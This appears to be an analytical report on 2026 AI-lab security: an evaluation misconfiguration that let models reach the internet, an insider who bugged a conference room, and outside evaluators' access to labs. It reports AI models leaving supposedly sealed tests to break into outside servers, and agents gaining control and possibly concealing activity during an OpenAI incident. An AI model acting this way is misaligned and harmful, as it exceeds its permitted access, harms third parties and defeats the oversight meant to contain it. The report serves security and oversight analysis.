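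Separate disclosure also hid how long the problem lasted. Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026) dated the incidents to May, which is right for Google, but Anthropic's first three went back to April. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) dates the fourth to January and says it involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Models could therefore reach the internet from supposedly sealed tests, at least occasionally, from January to May. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said at a conference in November that the firm had corrected the setup error the same day (EconoTimes, *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*, citing Bloomberg). If he meant the day Irregular learned of the error, the firm fixed it quickly, but by then the error was about half a year old.

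Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 runs but missed the fourth incident, which was in a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access. Staff noticed those transcripts in August while collecting material for METR's upcoming review of the case, so preparing for an outside review improved Anthropic's own search before the review began. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

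Google's involvement was the last to become public. On August 7, Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that he had asked Irregular whether any other clients were affected. A spokesperson said the investigation was continuing and declined to give details. Irregular later stated that it had told every relevant laboratory more than a week before then, so it presumably knew about Google when it answered him. At the start of its August account, Irregular said it had waited for "public comments from all relevant customers", although Google did not comment until September 18. Further down, it accurately referred to only "some of the relevant parties".

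Irregular may have been unable to name Google, since a testing firm usually owes its clients confidentiality. It could still have published the number of clients, incidents and victims without naming anyone. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected to the firm's claim that these were "not materially separate incidents". He said, "A shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident."

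Woodward is right, and Irregular is also wrong to trace the issue to "a single evaluation scenario", because each of Anthropic's first three incidents arose in a different one. The matching name explains only some of the break-ins and has nothing to do with the malicious package or the scan of 9,000 targets. In all the incidents, the models had internet access that they had been told they lacked, and a better procedure for choosing fictional names would not fix that.

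The Record also criticised Irregular for not saying whether the victims had been informed, which seems unfair because the firm says twice in its account that they had. Woodward fairly complained that the account gives no dates and doesn't name anyone responsible for the repairs. The UK institute did better with its own incident in the same month. It named the models, said how many events there were and when it detected them, and promised an independent review.

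The laboratories could have followed an early partial disclosure with a joint count. There is a case for letting each one publish separately, since each held its own transcripts, and Anthropic, which published a week after it started looking, might have taken much longer if four competitors and a supplier had needed to agree on the wording. But by about August 14 everyone involved had the facts to produce a joint count. Without one, reporters treated each announcement as a new breakout. CBS News introduced Meta's as the third time in recent weeks that an AI model had broken into another company.

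Constantin argued that four laboratories losing control of four models would point to a capability problem, whereas one badly configured environment points to a problem with managing suppliers. The correction was overdue but goes a little too far, because the model's judgement also had some influence on what happened within the limits the configuration set. The same opening was available in thousands of simulations, and in most of them the model never used it. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 come to about one in 23,500.

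### Whose job it was

The companies called the fault a misconfiguration, which suggests that someone at Irregular got a setting wrong. Anthropic also called it a "misunderstanding", which seems closer to the account that a person familiar with the matter gave Axios. That person said that the laboratories and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, and that Irregular's evaluations typically did have internet access. Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes essential, because real attackers use the internet and a test without it may underestimate the model.

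On this account, Anthropic wrote a prompt telling Claude that it had no internet access, Irregular ran a network that did have access, and nobody checked the prompt against the network. This was worse than either a sealed test or an openly connected one. A model that knows it is online has some reason to be careful about what it attacks, but these models had been told that anything they could reach was part of the exercise.

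Irregular controlled the network, so it should have known what the network could reach. It also chose the targets' names and was best placed to watch the traffic during tests. The firm says monitoring is hard because a hacking test fills its logs with hacking, and the usual tools flag all of it. OpenAI's responders had the same difficulty in June. This does make a model's intentions hard to judge, but nobody needs to judge them in a test that is supposed to be offline, because any connection to an outside address is wrong, however innocent it looks. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec thought the firm should have solved its monitoring problem before selling tests.

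Anthropic supplied models without the safeguards it puts on its public products, and it admits that those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. A laboratory that does this has a responsibility to check the sandbox, even when it belongs to another company. Before the first run, the laboratory could have an ordinary program try to reach a harmless outside address from inside the sandbox, and refuse to start the model if the attempt succeeded. Anthropic conceded that careful checks of this sort, or live monitoring of the logs by either side, would have revealed the problem sooner.

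It now says it will approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is a sensible rule for a laboratory, provided that its suppliers don't conclude that they have no responsibility themselves. When responsibility was shared, each side assumed the other had checked. OpenAI said it would agree on more details with its outside testers in advance, including who approves internet access, who watches the test and when it must stop. Even a one-page agreement listing every permitted connection would have exposed the contradiction between Anthropic's prompt and Irregular's network.

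Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that laboratories and testing firms are also reconsidering whether such tests should be online at all. Offline tests would be safer but less realistic. The UK institute's experience suggests that online tests need clear rules for internet use and security monitoring. Its evaluators deliberately allowed internet access and listed which networks the models could attack, but did not specify how the models could use the rest of the internet. Models took 19 unsanctioned actions, two of them by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on July 28, three days after the evaluation began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. Irregular's environment was also open to the internet, but nobody noticed for months because nobody there expected internet traffic.

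Responsibility towards the victims is harder to divide. They had no contract with Irregular or any laboratory, and those that Anthropic reached had not detected the intrusion. The laboratory may hold the transcript of its model's actions, while the tester holds the network records. A victim needs both to learn what the model took and whether it left anything behind. Irregular proposes that companies agree before an incident how to share such evidence. That agreement should include the victims, who otherwise have to ask two companies for records that neither is obliged to hand over quickly.

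## Recorders, leaks and protesters inside OpenAI's offices, 2026

A person inside a laboratory's office can learn secrets without breaking into its network. OpenAI dealt with three incidents involving its premises or staff within about two months. In August 2026, protesters demonstrated in its Washington office and in the lobby of its Bellevue office, near Seattle. On September 30, security staff found an audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Around October 1, the company parted with three researchers for mishandling sensitive information.

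### The recorder in the conference room

Most of the public evidence about the recorder comes from a criminal complaint, which the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) summarised on October 13. Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer on OpenAI's product team, of using or trying to use a device to intercept private conversations. He has pleaded not guilty, and no jury has heard the evidence.

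| Date in 2026 | Event | Whose account |
|---|---|---|
| September | Office cameras record Alfozan near the conference room nearly a dozen times | FBI |
| About September 28 | Someone, allegedly Alfozan, puts the recorder in the room | OpenAI and FBI |
| September 30 | OpenAI's staff find it | OpenAI and FBI |
| October 5 | A new camera records Alfozan entering the room and looking where the recorder had been | FBI |
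| About October 5 | Staff open an unattended bag in another room and find a similar recorder with his wallet and identification | FBI |
| October 9 | OpenAI dismisses him and the FBI arrests him | OpenAI and FBI |
| November 6 | He pleads not guilty | Court |
| November 24 | A judge agrees to release him on bond | Court |

Alfozan had no authority to enter the room or attend meetings there, according to the complaint. Executives used the room to discuss research, product plans and dealings with governments. ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026) noted that they also briefed government officials and business partners there, so the recorder could have captured other organisations' secrets too.

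OpenAI said it had no sign that Alfozan had improperly obtained model weights, source code or customer data. The statement did not mention conversations, which were all a microphone could capture. In November prosecutors reported finding hundreds of audio files on his personal computer. Slashdot's *Saudi National Charged In OpenAI Bugging To Be Released* (2026), quoting CNBC, reports that, according to prosecutors, dozens of these were meetings or conversations at OpenAI, recorded throughout September. Many touched on what "may be trade secrets".

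If the prosecutors are right about the dates, some of the recordings are older than the device in the conference room, which had been there for only about two days. In that case, somebody must have made them by other means, starting weeks before OpenAI's staff found the device. However, the prosecutors worded their description cautiously, and the defence has not yet had the chance to answer it at trial. A recording on an employee's computer also doesn't prove that anyone else has heard it.

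### The defence's position

Alfozan's lawyer, David Rizk, asked the court to release his client, arguing that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence for two of their theories, that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets and that he was working for Saudi Arabia as an unregistered agent. Prosecutors replied that Rizk was assuming, "without support", that their investigation was over, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

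The two sides may be talking about different things. Prosecutors say they have recordings that may contain secrets. To prove theft of trade secrets, they would probably have to show more, such as what the defendant meant to do with them. He is charged only with interception, which carries up to five years in prison.

Alfozan was initially kept in jail because of his Saudi ties, but he was later released despite them. On October 19, Judge Alex Tse found a "significant" risk that he would not appear in court, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). Prosecutors had cited his frequent contact with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family and a one-way flight to Riyadh on October 12. They also said that the Saudi government had first paid for his wife's and son's tickets and that a Saudi military official had later rebooked them. The defence replied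 that the official was married to his wife's sister and that his wife had left because of a visa problem, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting.

Five weeks later the same judge released Alfozan on bail. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said at the hearing (The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*). Alfozan has to wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California. He pays half of the $1 million bond, and three long-standing friends guarantee the rest (Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026)). At the October hearing, the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered to pay a bond of any amount, which Tse found "problematic".

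The trial starts on January 20, 2027. *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the trial judge worried that the defence was not getting all the evidence it should. Prosecutors also object to the defence's plan to review the evidence with Anthropic's Claude. One likely reason is that the recordings may contain OpenAI's secrets and Claude belongs to a competitor. A laboratory that calls the police should expect this sort of difficulty, because a defendant is entitled to examine the evidence against him, which may be the information the laboratory wanted to protect.

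### What worked and what came late

Forlini (2026) reports in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* that OpenAI's team that searches for listening devices found the recorder during a sweep of the conference room. A device planted at a random time between regular sweeps stays in place for half the interval on average, which is about 15 days with monthly sweeps and three or four days with weekly ones. OpenAI's team found the recorder after about two days, so either it inspects this room often or it was lucky with the timing.

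OpenAI said its own models then helped it understand the recorder and identify the employee. The company had an interest in advertising this, but a quick identification is credible, since it had a suspect in time to catch him on camera on October 5. Cameras outside the room had also recorded Alfozan nearby almost a dozen times, but this apparently helped only afterwards, as nobody is known to have asked why he was there until the sweep found something.

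*FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026) reported that there was no camera inside the room when the recorder was placed there. The company's pictures showed only an engineer in a corridor, where engineers are allowed to be. OpenAI later added a camera inside the room, which enabled the FBI to allege that he had entered the off-limits room and looked where the recorder had been placed.

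The limits on room access were the weakest part. OpenAI had a rule about who could use the room, but it evidently did not stop people from walking in. A badge reader that admitted only people with a reason to be there would have been cheap, and its log would have recorded repeated attempts. Executive meeting rooms are often easy to enter because the people who hold the most sensitive meetings are the least willing to wait at a door, and because assistants, caterers, technicians and guests all need to get in.

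Forlini called Alfozan's return on October 5 a "continued breakdown in security", which may be unfair. OpenAI told her that between September 30 and October 9 it suspended his network access, barred him from parts of the office, placed him on leave and took back his equipment, but she gives no dates for these steps. OpenAI had also agreed the timing of his dismissal with the FBI. If the restrictions were already in force on October 5, they failed badly. Otherwise, OpenAI and the FBI may have deliberately held off on restricting his access to see who came back for the recorder.

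Leaving a suspect in place may produce evidence, as it did here, and it keeps an innocent colleague from losing his job over a coincidence. But the suspect may also hide another device, and a second recorder turned up in his bag at about this time. A laboratory that waits should at least move its sensitive meetings elsewhere and cut whatever access to restricted systems it can without alerting him.

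### Three departures

The departure of the three researchers is much harder to assess. CBS News reported in October that OpenAI had parted with them around the first of the month for mishandling sensitive information. That could mean saving a document in the wrong folder, talking to a reporter, or sending research to a future employer. These call for different defences, from better storage rules for the first to possibly a lawsuit for the third.

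The date was a day after the sweep, but that is not evidence of a link with the recorder. Prosecutors' published account of the recorder concerns one engineer on the product team.

A company has decent reasons to say little when it dismisses people. They have a claim to privacy and may contest the decision, and a detailed description could reveal the secret again. But colleagues learn the rules from dismissals. If staff know only that three people mishandled something, careful employees may stop sharing information they are allowed to share, and some may wonder whether raising a safety concern counts as mishandling. OpenAI could tell its staff what kind of conduct led to the dismissals without naming anyone or describing the information.

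### Protesters and the distant model

The protesters matter to the security of a restricted system mainly because they test whether a stranger can get past reception. The model's weights are normally on servers in a data centre, possibly in another state, and staff use the model over the network. A protester inside the Bellevue office is therefore about as far from the weights as one on the pavement outside, unless someone keeps a copy on a laptop. What a person can learn in the office depends more on how far in they get and how long they stay.

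| Person | Might see, hear or use | Normally can't reach |
|---|---|---|
| Protester in the lobby | Staff, visitors, a screen at the front desk | Work areas, the internal network, the weights |
| Stranger on an office floor for ten minutes | Whiteboards, papers, open screens, conversations, perhaps an unlocked computer | The weights, if office computers can't copy them |
| Employee with a badge | Weeks of meetings, internal search tools, colleagues' trust | The weights, unless the job includes access or a colleague approves it |

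The unlocked computer is the most serious item in the second row. Anyone who sits down at it can do whatever its owner can, which may include running an unreleased model. The laboratory can limit this by making screens lock quickly and requiring a second approval for dangerous operations, so that one abandoned session is not enough to carry them out. It can also end the session remotely, but only after somebody notices.

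An office may also be the wrong place to investigate a misbehaving model. Logs of what the model did tend to appear on large screens in rooms full of people, where someone can photograph them. The draft SL5 standard deals with this by allowing protected information only in shielded rooms. A conference room where executives brief outside guests could hardly meet that standard, so a laboratory that follows it will need a second room, and its staff will need to be disciplined about which conversations they hold there.

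Protests can also weaken security indirectly. Guards watching a crowd may miss someone entering by a side door, and staff who leave in a hurry may leave their screens on. After a protest, it would be sensible to inspect the rooms that strangers entered and check what they could have seen there. Most protesters want the company to change its behaviour, so it would be a mistake to treat them all as possible thieves. A frightened or violent response would endanger people to protect weights that are not in the building.

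### Why conversation is harder to guard than weights

In a RAND study of July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 routes by which an attacker could obtain research secrets, and grade the defences in five levels. RAND listed six fewer routes for model weights, but the totals depend on how finely the researchers divided the routes. The difference between stealing secrets and stealing weights is more important than the difference in totals.

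Only machines need to read a model's weights, but people have to understand a research idea before it is useful. They put it on screens and whiteboards and discuss it at lunch. Encryption protects a file until somebody opens it, after which a camera can record it or someone can read it over that person's shoulder.

The cap on outgoing data that protects the weights can't stop somebody from carrying a recorder out in a pocket, and the laboratory's network sensors wouldn't detect it. Legal action is also uncertain when a departing employee takes ideas to the next job, because the law treats some of that knowledge as a trade secret and some as ordinary skill, and the two are hard to tell apart.

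A recording is harder to use than stolen weights, which a thief can run at once, because the listener has to work out which remarks matter. Executives are sometimes wrong about their own research, meetings refer to documents that are not read aloud, and plans may change within weeks. Using a training method also takes data, skilled people and a lot of computing power. Such recordings are therefore worth most to a rival laboratory or a state, and much less to a hobbyist.

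A laboratory with only one shielded room should therefore probably reserve it for the small number of discussions in which a few sentences give away most of the valuable information, such as why a new method works or how a restricted system got round its monitors. Protecting every product meeting the same way would be expensive and lead staff to ignore the rules.

### Watching the staff

Companies set up insider-risk programmes to find employees, contractors or, increasingly, AI agents that misuse legitimate access. These programmes limit each person's access to what the job requires, record unusual activity and assign a small team to investigate it. Carelessness also counts as insider risk, so the same team may handle both an engineer who forgets the rules and one who sells secrets.

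The complaint in the recorder case describes the kind of behaviour such a team looks for. Besides his appearances near the conference room, Alfozan allegedly used an internal productivity tool to ask about building addresses, meeting rooms and calendars. Forlini adds that he asked where leadership meetings were held. No single act here is damning on its own, because engineers walk down corridors and book rooms. The FBI also alleges that he used his wife's account to question a chatbot, which OpenAI's monitoring of staff accounts would have missed.

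Requiring several warning signs before flagging someone helps more than simply collecting more signs. Suppose, with invented figures, that a laboratory has 5,000 staff, five of them disloyal, and that a warning sign appears in 80% of disloyal staff and 2% of honest ones. An alert based on that sign alone would flag four disloyal people and about 100 honest ones, so 96% of those flagged would be innocent. If the laboratory waited for a second, independent sign with the same rates, it would flag about three disloyal people and two honest ones.

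Real signs are rarely independent. Somebody who organises meetings will both search the calendars and stand near the meeting rooms, so the second sign adds much less information about that person. Even on the generous assumptions, two of the five suspects have done nothing wrong and two spies have gone undetected. An alert therefore justifies asking a quiet question or checking a log, but it is a poor reason to suspend anyone.

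Regular background checks would probably have helped little here. Alfozan joined in July 2025. Under the draft standard, the company would have screened him again in August 2026 at the highest sensitivity level, or in January 2027 at the lowest. Even the earlier check might have found only that he had contacts in Saudi Arabia, which is true of most people from Saudi Arabia.

### Nationality

Officials emphasised Alfozan's nationality from the first day. Todd Blanche, the attorney general, described an alleged attempt "by a Saudi national" to steal sensitive communications, and the Justice Department put "Saudi national" at the top of its October announcement. By late November, prosecutors had not charged Alfozan with espionage, and the judge had said that there was no spy story. Saudi staff at other laboratories probably noticed the announcement more than the November hearing.

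The concern has some basis, because a government can put pressure on a citizen abroad through relatives at home. But a ban or a special watch list would be a crude response. Suppose that 100 of the 5,000 staff come from a country the laboratory worries about, and that 1 in 100 of them is disloyal, compared with 1 in 1,000 of the other staff. On average, the laboratory would have one disloyal employee in that group and about five among everybody else. Excluding the group would remove one of these six or so spies, along with 99 honest people. A state that knew about the rule would recruit somebody with a different passport.

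American law also generally forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, with narrow exceptions for some national security posts. The draft SL5 standard takes a better approach by sorting staff by how close their jobs bring them to the models. Its rule that senior staff report foreign contacts still falls more heavily on those with family abroad. The rule would be easier to accept if the laboratory treated a report as a request for help. If the secret police visit an engineer's brother, the engineer should be able to tell the company without expecting to lose access the next day.

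### Trust as a security measure

Close monitoring can discourage the reports a laboratory most needs. A colleague is often better placed than software to notice somebody repeatedly turning up near a room without a reason. Most people will mention this if they expect a discreet check, but far fewer will if they expect an arrest or a public dismissal. The same applies to an engineer who has made a mistake with a restricted system and could report it within minutes.

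Monitoring can also expose people who report the company, since their activity may look like a spy's in the access logs. The security team should not be able to see who uses a confidential reporting channel, and someone outside that team should decide whether it may investigate a person who has used one. These safeguards matter even where the law protects such reports, because legal protection is of little use to an employee whose manager has already read the complaint.

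Surveillance can still be useful when the workforce is honest, for example a well-placed camera at a door. The most effective measures in the recorder case monitored places more than people. Sweeping a conference room reveals nothing about an employee's messages, friends or religion, and a badge reader and camera there affect only those who go there. Reading everybody's private messages would have intruded on thousands of people and might well have missed a recorder that needed no network.

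These measures don't stop someone authorised to attend a meeting from recording it with a phone in their pocket. To reduce that risk, the laboratory has to keep the meeting small, have phones left outside and trust the people who remain. It can impose stricter rules on them, including searches at the door, if it explains why and applies the same rules to its executives.

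## Letting in the observers who should see: evaluators, inspectors and whistleblowers

Measures that keep spies and hobbyists away from a restricted system also keep out people who could judge whether it is dangerous. If only the laboratory can run a model and read its logs, nobody else can check the laboratory's account of it. Outsiders then learn of a problem when the laboratory tells them, a reporter finds out, or the model attacks somebody else's servers.

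Laboratories admit outside evaluators, but mostly on their own terms. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. At the time, METR staff were already working at Anthropic on a different question. That assessment and the one METR and Redwood Research carried out at OpenAI after the July attack are the best-documented cases of laboratories letting outsiders in.

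### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI locked the weights of its research model on July 23. When outside investigators arrived six days later to study the agents' behaviour, they could not run the model behind most of it. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that its own researchers couldn't either. Locking the weights was sensible containment, but it ruled out the most direct experiment, giving the model the same tasks with one thing changed to see whether it still attacked. Logs show what the agents did and how they reasoned, but give only hints of what they would have done under different conditions.

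The two sides agreed the terms on July 29. OpenAI set the period, June 26 to July 13, and the agreement listed seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had published the day before. They covered the models, their instructions, their actions, their reasoning, any concealment and any collaboration. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the benchmark had contributed to the misbehaviour. That question was worth asking, though the answer could also shift some blame onto a test that others had designed.

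The agreement left out three other questions on METR's list: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced it. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the company's own investigation and repairs. A regulator would probably have started with several of these. As a result, the investigators could say far more about the agents than about the company.

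OpenAI gave the investigators more data than originally planned. The plan was for them to spend two days with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice, and in mid-August gave them nearly 1,200 transcripts from agents that a simple search had linked to the message board. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. But they had no direct access to the company's systems and had to ask for each dataset.

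An outsider in this position needs a way to tell whether the company has held anything back. Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. This is a good check that other evaluators could use, but it depends on the copy of the board being complete. OpenAI made that copy on July 20, after agents had gained enough control to delete messages. The investigators thought deletions were unlikely but could not rule them out.

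OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but it had agreed from the start that the investigators could describe the scope and terms. It let them quote 30 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning, compared with more than 100 in their private version. It also removed some figures to protect its intellectual property. The investigators reported no other redactions that mattered to their conclusions. METR took no payment, but the team used roughly $400,000 in free computing credits.

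The investigators also described a pressure that no redaction clause covers. They knew a damaging report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and they wrote that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, although they stood by their conclusions. A laboratory could reduce this pressure by committing in advance to admit investigators after every serious incident, whatever earlier investigators had written.

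OpenAI also had outside help with its own inquiry. *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published, names the security company CrowdStrike among the advisers who validated key findings. Such advisers can examine technical matters that the independent investigators had agreed not to cover, but they advise OpenAI and have no duty to report to the public.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

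At Anthropic, METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff that worked there from August 12 to October 29 and held about 15 interviews. METR again took no payment but accepted free use of the company's models.

METR's team saw more of Anthropic's research than outsiders normally do. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes training metrics, computing budgets, test scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models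 and did not use them.

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times. But Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to the report, the company wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some of the missing items were hard to describe without revealing them.

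Readers can still examine the benchmark scores, which rose at about 1.9 times the earlier rate. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, so the scores alone don't show whether the pace of progress barely changed or nearly tripled. METR had additional evidence when it estimated a factor of about two, but Anthropic took out much of that evidence.

The access was still valuable because it let METR compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In its public August document, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in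 Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is somewhat persuasive. If its training data and metrics helped competitors move faster, publishing them as evidence of a dangerous acceleration would add to that acceleration. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material serves each purpose.

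A British House of Commons committee tested the argument by asking for the full text. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused in a letter of December 4, but accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). The committee's chair replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11 and arguing that the case against publishing the material did not apply to showing it to a committee in private (Byrne, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*).

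Byrne has the stronger argument here, though Anthropic could reasonably worry about how securely a parliamentary office would store the document. The company could let a few members read it in a guarded room, without taking copies, and have METR's staff there to explain it. Mowshowitz would go further and have the US Congress subpoena the company.

### How much to show

A laboratory can also choose how the evaluator reaches the model. The usual options, roughly from the least exposing to the most, are these:

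| Access | What the evaluator can do | What the laboratory risks |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Put questions to the model and read its answers | Distillation, if the evaluator or a thief collects enough answers |
| Logs | Read what the model did and how it reasoned in earlier runs | Research secrets, other people's data, details of attacks |
| Supervised work in a secure room | Study the model's internal workings without taking a copy | Whatever the evaluator can remember, or smuggle past a guard |
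| A copy of the weights | Run any test on the evaluator's own machines | The whole model, permanently |

The order is only approximate, since a log can reveal a research method that no number of queries would. Both METR teams had logs or internal data but could not query the models that mattered most. A laboratory that wants to know whether a model will misbehave again would do better to use both, drawing a possible explanation for an incident from the logs and testing it with queries.

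Document review involves even less contact with the model. In early 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted Anthropic report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. Such a review lets an outsider check whether the company's reasoning is coherent and whether the public version leaves out anything important. It can't show that the company ran its tests properly.

An evaluator who can only query a model can try only so many prompts, chosen by guessing what might go wrong, and may misunderstand why the model answered as it did. Many methods for examining a model's internal workings also need gradients, which measure how small changes inside the model would alter its output, and anyone who can compute gradients freely normally has the weights.

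### The reading room

Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish proposed solving this with a secure reading room, in a forum post written after a Mistral model leaked in January 2024. According to the reporting they relied on, Mistral had shared the full model with a few other companies, and an employee of one of them leaked it. The three expected laboratories to respond by letting outsiders only query their models, which would prevent such leaks but make audits shallow.

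Volkov and colleagues suggested that auditors use the kind of sealed room in which intelligence agencies and the nuclear and aerospace industries do sensitive work. Phones would be banned and the room shielded, much as in a Red Zone, so that auditors could work freely with the weights inside. The main drawbacks are the cost of building and running the room and the inconvenience to auditors who would rather work at home. Volkov and colleagues left open whether an auditor's output would fall by a fifth or by nine-tenths. They thought several laboratories and universities could share rooms, which might also let academics study leading models.

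Their cheaper alternative is a locked-down laptop. It would have no USB port, printer connection or other easy way to copy data, and would serve only as a screen and keyboard for a system at the laboratory. The laboratory could watch for unusual activity and lock the laptop remotely, but it couldn't detect someone photographing the screen with a phone, which is the main reason to prefer a room.

Neither method stops a visitor from remembering a training budget or the idea behind a new technique, and much of what Anthropic redacted was probably this kind of information. A reading room would therefore have made it safer for METR to work with the weights, but Anthropic would still have had the same reason to control what METR published.

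### RUSI's framework

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, published the most thorough attempt at common rules in May 2026. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) consulted 39 experts, including staff from leading laboratories, for *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", but nobody has settled what is sufficient, and the paper starts from that gap.

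The framework sorts access into three levels. At the lowest, an evaluator can query the model and see only basic documentation. The middle level adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, and permission to train it further on new data. At the highest, the evaluator sees the weights, architecture and training data. A laboratory then compares the kind of access with seven security risks:

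- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its abilities from what the evaluator sees
- manipulation of the model
- bypassing of its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- stolen credentials
- access that continues after it should have ended

Hurel and colleagues give each combination an indicative severity so that the protection can match the danger. They want evaluators to get only the access and data their test requires, for a limited time. They also want developers and evaluators to plan on the assumption that an intruder will get in somewhere. The safeguards may be technical, procedural or contractual, and the framework assigns each to the developer, the evaluator or both. Assigning them this way would have been useful at Irregular, where each side thought the other had checked the network.

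The longer-term plan is for the industry to agree on names for the levels of access, adopt shared security standards, and revise both as threats change. All of this is voluntary. Google supported the project, which may explain some of its emphasis on protecting developers, although the framework also contains a long argument that too little access makes evaluations worse. The framework does not cover government regulators or police, who may have legal powers to demand more access.

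The list of risks deals mainly with people misusing their access, and no category specifically covers a model breaking out of the evaluator's environment. Gemini models did that at Irregular in the month the framework came out, though the public didn't know until September. A revised version should cover whether the evaluator can contain the model as well as whether it can keep information confidential.

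### Evaluators with their own desks

In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic began moving from having outside evaluators visit to having them work in-house. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that a METR team was getting "employee-like access". 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, reported that the team's six members had company hardware, office space, and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis. It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and has held early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

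Anthropic and the other companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. At the end of November, Dario Amodei proposed legislation that would put evaluators inside leading laboratories, so that independent evaluation would no longer depend on each company's goodwill.

Residents have advantages over visitors. They can look for data themselves and notice things nobody thought to ask about. They can also see how staff use a model long before its release. After an incident, they could start the same day, with working logins and some idea of whom to ask. The investigators at OpenAI arrived ten days after the company began stopping the agents, and needed three visits to get a nearly complete set of transcripts.

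A laboratory that has no veto over an evaluator's verdict can still decide how much of the supporting evidence readers see. METR published its assessment of Anthropic's research three weeks after the October announcement, but Anthropic removed most of the best evidence.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to this sort of reliance on private judgement, although she works at METR. She considers talk of "auditing" and "verifying" premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might escape human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. A financial auditor can compare a company's books with accounting rules, but an AI evaluator has no equivalent rules, and a model may have learned to do well on the available tests.

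She is probably right about the state of the science, but that is a reason to publish more of what residents find rather than to keep them out. Other researchers could then criticise their methods. Without publication, residents might become good at judging one company's models while everyone else learned very little from them.

Resident evaluators may also grow too friendly with their hosts. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in a company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR refuses payment, which helps, but its residents use Anthropic's offices, equipment and computing credits, and the company can presumably end the arrangement. The American nuclear regulator handles a similar problem by placing its own inspectors at power plants and rotating them to another site after a few years. A law on AI evaluators could likewise give them fixed terms and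 let someone other than the laboratory choose them.

### Does every extra observer add risk?

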